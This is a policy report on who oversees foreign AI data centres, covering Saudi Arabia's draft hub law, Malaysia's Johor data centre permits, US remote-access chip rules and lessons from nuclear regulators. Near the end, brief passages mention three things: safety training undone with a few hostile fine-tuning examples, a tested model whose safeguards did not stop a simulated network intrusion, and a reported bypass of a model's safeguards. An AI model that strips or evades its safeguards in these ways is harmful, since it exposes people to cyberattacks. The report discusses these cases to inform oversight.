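The virtual hub would be the easiest for an ordinary company to use because it needs no agreement between governments. The customer's content would come under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the designated state's courts and public authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Content includes the software, applications and data that a customer stores or processes, so a model's weights would presumably count. Foreign courts could order the provider to disclose or preserve content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the courts' final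 orders.

Disputes over content in a virtual hub would therefore go to the designated state's courts. For the other two kinds of hub, much depends on the agreement between the states. The law firms that summarised the draft describe no tribunal for disputes between Saudi Arabia and a guest country, so each agreement would need its own procedure.

### What Saudi Arabia would keep

A "competent authority", which the Council of Ministers has not yet named, would approve guest countries, operators and service providers. It would also keep a register of hubs and monitor whether they meet international standards for data security, privacy and lawful conduct.

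The Council of Ministers could end any agreement or approval if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased, or in order to protect Saudi Arabia's safety, national security or sovereignty. The law would then continue to apply to a virtual hub for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data. Private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for a period set in the agreement between the states.

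Saudi officials could enter a private hub only in an emergency, such as a fire. In a virtual hub, they could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's affairs. Under a general clause, nothing in the law would prejudice the country's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.

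These broad powers suit a government in a crisis better than a regulator doing routine work. The summaries mention no regular Saudi inspections, no graded fines and no power to order an operator to fix a fault. A drastic sanction is hard to use for a minor failing, as Türkiye's nuclear regulator found when it could not fine a company under Russian rules.

The draft was still not law by late 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, and no report of an enactment or a revised text had appeared by early December. Saudi Arabia has been active on other AI policy. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) counts a responsible AI policy, a national AI risk management framework and draft guidelines on AI cyber security among recent Saudi measures, but its main list does not include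 the hub law.

### A stolen model

Suppose an American company trains a model in a Saudi hub. Intruders copy the weights and use the model, without its safeguards, to rob customers of Saudi banks. The intruders may still have access to the hub. Private hubs serve only governments, so the company would be in an extended or virtual hub under American law. The table applies the draft's terms to both types.

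| | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect? | American authorities. Saudi officials may enter in an emergency, unless the states agree otherwise | American authorities may investigate the content. Saudi officials can probably inspect the building and the provider |
| Who must be told? | Whoever American law or the agreement between the states names | Whoever American law names |
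| Who can order a halt? | American authorities. The Saudi Council of Ministers can end the agreement | American authorities. Saudi officials can "take action" against a harmful act, and the Council can cancel its approval |

The emergency power seems designed for physical danger. A Saudi official could argue that a theft of model weights was a national emergency, but the American government could disagree, and the dispute would give the intruders more time.

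None of the law-firm summaries mentions a duty to notify Saudi authorities of an incident. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* reports that virtual hubs must keep transparent compliance records, but these would help officials only if they knew when to ask for them. The Saudi central bank might learn of the theft from customers before it heard from the company.

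Stopping the hub would be no simpler. The power to "take action" applies when hosting or processing the content could itself be the harmful act, which would cover intruders running the stolen model on the hub's own chips but not intruders who had copied it and were running it elsewhere. Ending the arrangement would be too slow, since the customer would have the 120 days to leave. Saudi Arabia could cut the electricity, but O'Connell reports that it would promise in its agreements to safeguard a hub's connections and resources.

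Without the hub law, Saudi Arabia would have a stronger claim to authority over the company. The company would be working on Saudi territory, and the territorial principle also covers conduct with substantial effects there, as Richardson and colleagues explain. Under the draft law, Saudi Arabia would give up much of that claim over the hosted content, although Saudi police could presumably still pursue the thieves.

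### From Estonia's registries to training runs

The first data embassy had the much narrower purpose of keeping the Estonian state running if its computers at home failed. Estonia suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep its government data and essential registries in a legally protected facility there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

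Bahrain opened the idea to businesses in 2018 with a law that lets foreign law govern data in designated cloud services. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) says the Saudi draft goes further because it covers computing as well as storage and offers three kinds of hub.

This step changes who bears the risk. If Estonia protects its registries poorly, the harm falls mostly on Estonians, so Luxembourg loses little by leaving oversight to Estonia. A hub that trains or serves powerful models could harm people who are neither its customers nor citizens of the guest country. The embassy comparison is therefore much weaker for an AI campus than for a government's backup files, where it is persuasive.

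The Forum wrote its paper with the consultancy Bain & Company. It proposes a framework for "digital embassies", its term for these arrangements, with five parts: political commitment, a legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Several of its proposals would help in the stolen-model case:

- Independent overseers, for example a joint commission, would regularly review monitoring data, audit results and important changes.
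- Operators would keep tested plans for responding to incidents and for escalating them.
- Outside auditors would check the site, and specialists would evaluate the safety of the AI in proportion to the sensitivity of the work.
- Operators would publish summaries of the findings.

The paper warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections", which describes the Saudi draft's main weakness well. But the framework mostly protects the guest from the host. It would log every access request by the host state and permit encryption for which no intermediary holds the keys. These protections make sense for Estonia's registries, but they would also keep a Saudi inspector from seeing what was running in a hub. A joint commission could solve this problem if the host had seats on it and could call an urgent meeting, but the framework is voluntary and leaves such details to the parties.

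### Humain and the bodies above it

Much of the computing would probably belong to Humain, an AI company launched in 2025 by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Marks's *The Landlord Question* gives its targets as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its main agreements are described in BCLP's *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026), Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) and the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

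| Partner | Home state | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Up to 500 megawatts |
| AMD and Cisco | United States | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, through a joint venture |
| Amazon Web Services | United States | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 |
| center3, part of the telecoms group stc | Saudi Arabia | Up to 1 gigawatt, starting with 250 megawatts, through a joint venture |

These plans add up to 2.55 gigawatts, more than Humain's own target for 2030. Some of them probably overlap, since center3 develops and runs data centres while Nvidia and AMD supply chips. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's first delivery would be only 18,000 chips, which would need very roughly 25 to 35 megawatts.

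The bodies that might oversee the hubs also promote AI. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), one candidate for the competent authority, oversees the personal data law. It has also led the national AI strategy, whose six pillars include investment, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA and the Public Investment Fund and is also prime minister. If SDAIA were chosen, he would therefore have authority over the regulator, the Council of Ministers that could close a hub, and the company with the most to lose from a closure.

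CST is the other obvious candidate. In its consultation notice (2025), it asks for comments on the draft and advertises the country's "cutting-edge digital infrastructure". The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology leads the wider framework, supported by specialised regulators, according to Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves*. The ministry is also seeking investors. In September 2026 the minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, met leaders from OpenAI, Dell and venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, as Al-Kinani (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem*. The government could still create a separate body, but the draft does not appear to require one.

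### What the law would buy, and at what price

Supporters say companies will pay for certainty about the law. Many countries restrict where their citizens' data may go, so companies often build a data centre in each market. Ksenia Andreeva, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Practitioner Perspective* (2025), calls the hubs an important alternative because data could leave a country but remain under its law. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons thinks European data and AI rules could apply in a hub without a complex procedure. Both work for firms that advise on such projects, so they have some interest in the law's success.

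Marks offers the best evidence for this side, and he isn't promoting the draft. He asks whose law governs the weights when an American laboratory trains a model in Saudi Arabia, and whether Riyadh could block a demand from Washington to disclose them. He thinks the lack of settled answers partly explains why the announced training partnerships are thin, while contracts for running finished models are much larger. The draft would answer both questions for a virtual hub under American law. American law would govern the weights, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final American court orders.

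But this is one analyst's judgement, and Marks also offers another explanation. American laboratories have committed most of their training to suppliers such as Microsoft and Google through 2027, so a better law might bring little extra training before then. Companies have also invested without the law. Nvidia made its deal while the consultation was open, Amazon's Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December 2026, and Khazna, the Emirati developer of Stargate UAE, plans a 200-megawatt Saudi campus. Bahrain's experience suggests that such a law may attract users slowly. The Forum's paper cites one country whose law applies there, Switzerland, under an arrangement that dates from 2022, four years after Bahrain passed its law.

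Computer Weekly reported that some analysts suspected another motive, that embassy status could help Saudi Arabia obtain chips the United States was restricting. The United States approved sales to Humain in November 2025 without the law in place, so the law was evidently not a condition. Applying foreign law in the data centres could even make chips harder to get. If Saudi Arabia designated China, Chinese courts would have jurisdiction over a Chinese customer's content processed on American chips, and the United States would almost certainly object.

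The evidence against the law is also indirect, since no hub yet operates under it. The closest comparison is Akkuyu, where Russia owns the plant but Turkish law still governs licensing and inspection. Under the draft, Saudi Arabia would give up more legal authority than Türkiye did. The foreign state might not use the authority it gained. Its data regulator may be as reluctant to send inspectors to Riyadh to protect Saudi residents as the American nuclear regulator was to consider the effects on Filipinos in the Bataan case.

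Electricity demand gives the host another reason to keep some control. Marks cites a Saudi research centre's estimate that AI data centres could use up to 11.6 per cent of the country's power by 2030 if growth is high. The Forum suggests protecting foreign hubs for a limited time when domestic demand surges. In a shortage, that could mean cutting supply to Saudi households or factories before a foreign hub.

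The Council of Ministers may close any hub that threatens the country. This power is a safeguard, but investors have reason to fear it because "national security" and "sovereignty" can cover almost anything. Precise rules would serve both the state and investors better. A company could plan more easily around a duty to report serious incidents to Saudi officials within a day, or a right for them to suspend a compromised system for a week, than around an open-ended threat of closure. Saudi Arabia could write such terms into its agreements for private and extended hubs. Virtual hubs need no agreement between states, so the terms would have to go into the law itself or the conditions for approving a provider.

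## Malaysia: data centres approved through permits, power and water

Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, while Saudi Arabia's hubs still existed only in a draft law. Malaysia approved its data centres through offices that already handled investment, trade, planning, electricity and water, and added two vetting bodies after the boom had begun. These offices have rejected some projects over water and power, but Malaysian rules do not require a data centre to disclose who uses its chips.

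### The boom in Johor

The boom is centred on Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. W.Media's *Johor Tightens the Reins on Data Center Development* (2024) puts the state's starting capacity at 10 megawatts. In September 2024 Johor had 10 data centres operating, seven more in development and 36 applications under review, according to The Star's *First phase of Johor's data centre strategic plan set for completion* (2024). By November 2026, 19 were operating.

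National figures mix finished and planned sites. The investment and trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in November that 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Fewer than half of them were running (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, gives the country's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the minister's figure.

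Both American and Chinese money drove the growth. *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann, explains that rivalry between the two countries pushed companies from both to expand in South-East Asia. One of the largest owners is DayOne, the Singapore-based developer of the 473-megawatt Nusajaya site. Its lenders have committed 30 billion ringgit, or roughly $7.3 billion, to its Johor sites (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). The Malaysian conglomerate YTL is another owner.

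Officials can learn little about who uses a data centre's chips from the owner's name. According to a New York Times report that Tan cites, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a YTL data centre in Johor on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. A Malaysian official visiting that site would have had to look beyond two companies to identify Alibaba as the customer.

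### Who approves a data centre

| Body | Level | Part in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) | Federal | Approves investments and keeps records of operators and tenants |
| Data Centre Task Force | Federal, since February 2025 | Approves projects |
| Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | Federal | Issues permits for chips leaving the country; visits data centres |
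| Data Centre Development Coordination Committee | Johor, since June 2024 | Vets applications to build in the state |
| Planning authorities | Johor | Grant planning permission after a technical evaluation |
| Tenaga Nasional | National electricity company | Connects sites to the grid |
| Water authorities | Johor | Limit the treated water that sites may use |

The task force had approved 27 data centre projects worth about 226 billion ringgit ($55 billion) by October 2026, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026).

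In its first five months, the Johor committee rejected four of 14 applications from foreign operators (29 per cent). Its vice-chairman, Lee Ting Han, said the main reason was that operators had not shown how they would reduce their use of water and energy (New Straits Times, *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids*, 2024). Malay Mail (2024) reported that some had also chosen places without adequate utilities, where they could have strained the local water supply. The committee also examines plans for jobs and wages.

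Four refusals are a small sample, and Johor lost little by making them because many more applicants were waiting. They still show that the committee was willing to say no, which the Philippine nuclear commission never did at Bataan.

### Water and power

The water limits have probably affected more projects than the refusals. Developers first applied for 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reports that the approved amount, for the 19 operating centres, equals 1.05 per cent of the state's average output. The state government cited this figure when it denied that data centres had lowered reservoir levels.

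The limit looks tight. At the rate Syed and colleagues calculated for evaporative cooling in the UAE, 21 million litres a day would cool about 300 megawatts of chips. Johor's climate is different, so this is only a rough guide, but a state planning for gigawatts would have to steer developers towards other cooling methods or other sources of water.

Johor has also stopped accepting applications for what it calls Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres, which officials describe as heavy water users. In the industry, tiers normally grade how well a site's power and cooling would withstand a fault. If officials meant these grades, they were using a measure of reliability to limit water use.

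Electricity is a harder limit because new supply takes years to build. The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031 (Xinhua, *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply*, 2026). That would be 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, up from 6 per cent in 2026, and would absorb over 90 per cent of the growth in generation. Tenaga Nasional plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on the grid, but major upgrades take five to ten years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centres could account for about 40 per cent of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, 2026).

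Malaysia has responded by requiring operators to show they have their own power and water supplies before they connect to the grid, which should also discourage speculative bookings. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for unused power. The approved total of 23,500 megawatts is about 70 per cent of the thermal generating capacity that BMI expects Malaysia to have in 2028, so much of it will probably never be built.

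Even so, residents have started to object. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (July 2026) described protests over a complex at Johor's southern tip as the first of their kind in the country.

### The 2025 permit for chips leaving Malaysia

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, including chips that are only passing through. The trade ministry introduced the rule after allegations that smugglers were moving restricted chips through Malaysia. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips.

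The rule relies on a general clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, because the chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods. Under that clause, anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The ministry presented the permit as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

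The exporter's honesty is the weak point, since a smuggler will not apply for a permit. The Megaspeed affair, the most prominent test of the rule so far, shows how the government responds when a foreign authority suspects a breach:

- **10 November 2026.** Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority".
- **13 November.** His ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and whether they had left lawfully. It added that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring and had not cleared the company.
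- **18 November.** Malaysia was investigating the alleged re-exports and had asked Washington to clarify its new restrictions, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).
- **24 November.** The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips. MIDA prepared to advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The ministry promised action against anyone found to have broken the law.

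Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, and the allegation may be wrong. Even so, the ministry was asking customs for basic facts 16 months after it introduced the permit. Without an import licence, it had no obvious count of the chips that had entered the country to compare with the number still in the racks.

The permit requirement also does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Johor remotely, because the chips never leave Malaysia. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

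### The American rule on remote access

American export law had the same gap. BIS, the US export control agency, concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover selling computing over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore lawfully rent one abroad.

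*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) closed most of this gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule sets two separate licence requirements that matter to Malaysia.

The first depends on the customer. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. Officials decide each application individually.

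Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, an advanced chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the limit. They would draw roughly one megawatt, less than 0.1% of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings.

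The second requirement depends on the destination. Anyone sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The requirement also covers transfers between companies inside those countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

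| Case in Malaysia | Is a US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American cloud company receives chips for its own data centre and serves no Chinese companies | No, but the exporter must report |
| A Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| Either operator supplies a Chinese company above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
| Either operator runs a product recommendation system for a Chinese online shop | Not because of the customer, but the Malaysian operator still needs one because of the destination |
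| A data centre was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule took effect | Yes, by about 17 February 2027, or it risks losing access to future exports |

Operators must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers, so a data centre that switches from a European tenant to a Chinese one needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 opinion. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

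BIS will also monitor which countries tolerate evasion, and may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on them or lower their status in the export control system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A Malaysian official who wants to influence it therefore has to persuade both bodies as well as BIS.

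Malaysia complied quickly. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Johari said that operators should follow it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had formally set out its requirements.

Before BIS published the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had already stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value in a week. Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, guessed that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. The exemption for American companies gives them a clear advantage over local competitors. Malaysia may end up with fewer Chinese tenants and depend more heavily on American ones.

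### Whether anyone checks the models

The American rule does not require anyone to find out what a customer trains. The one partial exception is that an operator using the exemption for recommendation systems must know that its Chinese customer is running one. BIS also used the new rule to remove a control on model weights that it had never enforced. The rule therefore sets no limit on how dangerous a model an Indian or European company can train in Johor.

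Malaysian law requires little disclosure of who uses a data centre. MIDA's records evidently include tenants, since the ministry used them to establish that one of the blacklisted companies was not a tenant in Malaysia. But data centres do not have to disclose the end users behind those tenants. Nvidia is stricter than the government. Teoh reports that it requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

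Security incidents are also hard to see from outside. Lee said in November 2026 that no data centre in Johor had reported being affected by a cyberattack (The Star's *No Johor data centres hit by cyberattacks so far, says exco* (2026)). This may be true, but it depends on operators reporting incidents, and a theft of model weights can go unnoticed even by its victim.

Malaysia published voluntary guidelines on AI ethics in 2024, and its Digital Ministry began work on an AI governance law the following year. If the law applies only to those who develop or use AI in Malaysia, it could miss a foreign company that rents chips in Johor, trains a model there and releases it elsewhere. To reach that company, the law would have to place duties such as customer checks and incident reports on the data centre operator or cloud provider. The government would then need staff with the skills to understand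 the reports.

### Can these agencies judge AI risk?

Malaysia's experience supports using existing agencies for the problems they already understand. A committee of officials in Johor could reject sites with too little water without a new law on AI or foreign advisers. The utilities had engineers who could calculate the load, the harm from a mistake would fall on local voters, and an operator cannot easily hide how much water it uses. By contrast, regulators in countries new to nuclear power took years before they could refuse anything.

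The same agencies are badly placed to judge the risks of a model or the security of its weights. Those risks cannot be metered like power or water, and the people harmed may live in other countries. The agencies' main task also conflicts with this kind of oversight. MIDA exists to attract investment, and data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Lee, who helps to lead Johor's vetting committee, is also the state's executive councillor for investment and trade. Refusing a data centre that would use a lot of water fits that role because it leaves more water for the next investor, but asking a paying tenant what it is training does not.

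It is also hard to tell how many people do this work or what training they have. IAEA teams counted the inspectors at the Turkish and Bangladeshi nuclear regulators and published the gaps in their skills, but no comparable body reviews the offices that approve data centres. The trade ministry's staff visit the sites, which gives Malaysia the beginnings of an inspectorate. However, the ministry has described the visits only as monitoring, and monitoring tasks such as counting chips are different work from testing whether an intruder could copy a model.

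Much of the computing in Malaysia runs shops, social media and ordinary business software, which needs no AI specialist to supervise it, and requiring a special licence for each of those sites would waste scarce staff time. The few sites large enough to train or serve the most capable models do need specialist supervision, but Malaysia cannot identify them reliably while operators may keep their end users secret. Every new project already needs federal and state approval, so either government could make disclosure of end users a condition without waiting for an AI law.

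## What the cases share, and how data centres differ from reactors

| Case | Whom the regulator answers to | Form of contract | Regulator before the contract? | Staffing | Recorded refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, Bataan | The government, under martial law until 1981 | State utility bought the plant with American loans | A licensing commission, but no independent regulator | Nobody to replace disqualified commissioners | None by the commission; the Supreme Court stopped the licensing |
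| UAE, Barakah | Minister of Presidential Affairs; the Cabinet appoints the board | State company bought four reactors from a Korean-led team | Yes, by three months | 17 people in 2009, 254 in early 2025 | No public refusal; first operating licence almost three years after the builder's handover |
| Türkiye, Akkuyu | Linked to the energy ministry; the president appoints the board | Build-own-operate | No separate regulator until 2018 | 211 of 381 posts filled in 2022 | No public refusal; approval of the site data took almost five years |
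| Bangladesh, Rooppur | The science ministry, which is delivering the plant | Turnkey, on a Russian loan | Yes, by almost three years | 147 of 164 posts filled in 2022 | No licence by the planned launch date; granted nine days later |
| UAE–US AI campus | No regulator identified | Emirati developer, American operators and chips | No | None identified | None by Emirati authorities; the United States held back chips |
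| Saudi Arabia, draft hub law | Authority not yet named | Agreements between states, or approval of a provider | Not applicable | None yet | None; no hub operates under the draft |
| Malaysia, Johor | Federal and state governments | Private investment under permits | Ordinary agencies, yes; special vetting bodies came after the boom began | No published count | Johor's committee rejected four of its first 14 applications |

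### Independence, suppliers and staff

The regulators with refusals on record have weaker legal protection than those without. The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, has its own budget and board but no known refusal. Bangladesh's regulator sits under the ministry that is delivering the plant, but a launch that the prime minister was due to attend did not go ahead without its licence. The state's investment councillor is vice-chairman of Johor's committee, which still turned away more than a quarter of its first applicants.

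Refusing probably had minor consequences in Johor and at Rooppur, but it would have been ruinous at Bataan, where the government had already borrowed the money and started building. Because the consequences depend heavily on when the government asks for approval, the number of refusals is weak evidence of how good a regulator is.

In all four nuclear cases, the government chose its supplier before a separate, well-staffed regulator could advise on the choice. The UAE recovered best because it hired experienced foreigners, who reviewed the plant before construction started.

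Each of these countries also relied on the supplier state for rules, reviews or training, but they differed in whether anyone else gave a second opinion. FANR hired American and European contractors, and Türkiye's regulator has sent staff to other countries' regulators. Bangladesh's regulator gets most of its technical support from a Russian state body. New regulators showed independent judgement mainly on local questions, such as the river barrier at Rooppur and the water supply in Johor. The main exception is the 31 design changes at Barakah after Fukushima, when regulators in many countries were asking for similar changes.

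Finding staff took longer than finding money. Türkiye's regulator still had 45 per cent of its posts vacant 12 years after the agreement with Russia, although the state was paying for students to train abroad. For the AI cases, no outside body has counted how many officials could question an operator about the security of its models.

### Twelve years against nineteen months

The UAE published its nuclear policy in April 2008 and licensed its first reactor to operate in February 2020, almost 12 years later. It announced the AI campus in May 2025. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 9 June that year, and Nagraj reported the first two buildings complete in December 2026, about 19 months after the announcement and less time than a two-year master's degree takes.

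The contrast is somewhat overstated, because the nuclear figure includes the long wait for Barakah's operators and the campus buildings may not yet be full of chips. AI projects also run late. Epoch AI noted that a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman was more than a year behind schedule. But in November 2025 it forecast that the campus's whole first gigawatt would be working around January 2028. The war may have disrupted that schedule, but if the schedule holds, an Emirati regulator founded today would have about a year to prepare.

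Setting up a regulator late does less damage in AI than in nuclear power, however. A host cannot move a reactor away from a fault line, but it can order a working data centre to screen its customers or guard its weights better, and operators replace the chips every few years anyway. Only the choices about land, cooling and blast protection are hard to reverse, and planners and engineers already understand those. The comparison with reactors therefore overstates how much a host must have ready before construction. Later orders cannot undo the theft of model weights, though, and thieves can copy them on the first day of operation.

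### A licence for something that keeps changing

A nuclear regulator approves one design on one site, and the owner needs permission before changing anything important to safety. A data centre's building and power supply are nearly as fixed, but a tenant can replace its AI model without sending anyone to the site.

Small changes to an AI system may matter as much as large ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. Tests of the original model would no longer apply to the altered one. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes a "last mile problem". He thinks inspectors could monitor the world's ten largest data centres fairly easily, but might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing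 its research.

Brundage also compares the time available for a response. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats would have time to react. In AI, a dangerous change might take hours, minutes or seconds, although he stresses that nobody knows how long it would take. Even the fastest international inspections would be too slow to catch a change that quick. Wasil notes that the chemical weapons inspectorate can start a special inspection within 12 hours of giving notice.

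This weakens the case for a one-time approval of models much more than the case for licensing operators. A licence can require an operator to maintain certain controls whatever its tenants are running. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies seven that a national regulator could mandate and that vendors already offer:

- counting the queries a model receives
- checking customers' identities and tracing their requests
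- licensing each deployment
- filtering what the model produces
- keeping its use inside one jurisdiction
- limiting the rate of use
- switching the model off

Operators' own records are another source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network traffic and power draw for billing, and that regulators could use these logs now. In one line of research, software analysing such data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

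Even with that figure, most of the jobs the software flags can be false alarms. Suppose a country's data centres run 1,000 large jobs a month, of which 20 are training runs, and the software errs 5 per cent of the time in each direction. It would correctly flag 19 of the training runs, but also 49 other jobs. A small office could follow up 68 cases a month. Tenants who disguise the work or divide it among several providers are a harder problem. Nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion, and its accuracy falls when training is spread out.

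### No reference plant

FANR could use a Korean safety evaluation because Barakah copied a Korean plant, and the IAEA's standards gave both regulators a common idea of what such an evaluation should cover. An AI host has only partial equivalents of these.

The nearest equivalent to a borrowed review is a government's test of a particular model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the testers asked it to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the break-in. A host with no testers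 of its own could rely on that result, much as FANR relied on Korean findings. But the result covers one model at one date and does not help the host judge whether the data centre holding the model is secure.

Training thresholds are easier to copy, because they are just numbers. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari points out that the EU, British and American approaches have all depended on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent way to verify them. A host that copied the threshold would also depend on figures it could not independently verify.

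Some researchers want to apply the nuclear safety case, a structured argument that a plant is safe in specified scenarios, to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that advances in AI safety research have made this easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews related proposals, including a rule that developers must prove their risks fall below a level set in advance. A host country could require a safety case now, but would struggle to evaluate it. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from long records of past failures, while *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear, so an inexperienced regulator would have little basis for disputing a developer's estimate.

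FANR's evidence was also incomplete, because Barakah's reference plant had not yet operated when FANR licensed construction. But FANR still had far more evidence than any AI host can get.

### Cutting off supply from a distance

A supplier can cut off access to an AI model within hours, whereas a reactor can keep running for some time during a dispute with its supplier if it has fuel in stock. Bangladesh had two years' fuel in stock by December 2026.

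On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, firms and government offices in countries allied to the United States also lost access, with no notice and no claim under their contracts.

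The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. There was no published standard for deciding who was right. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

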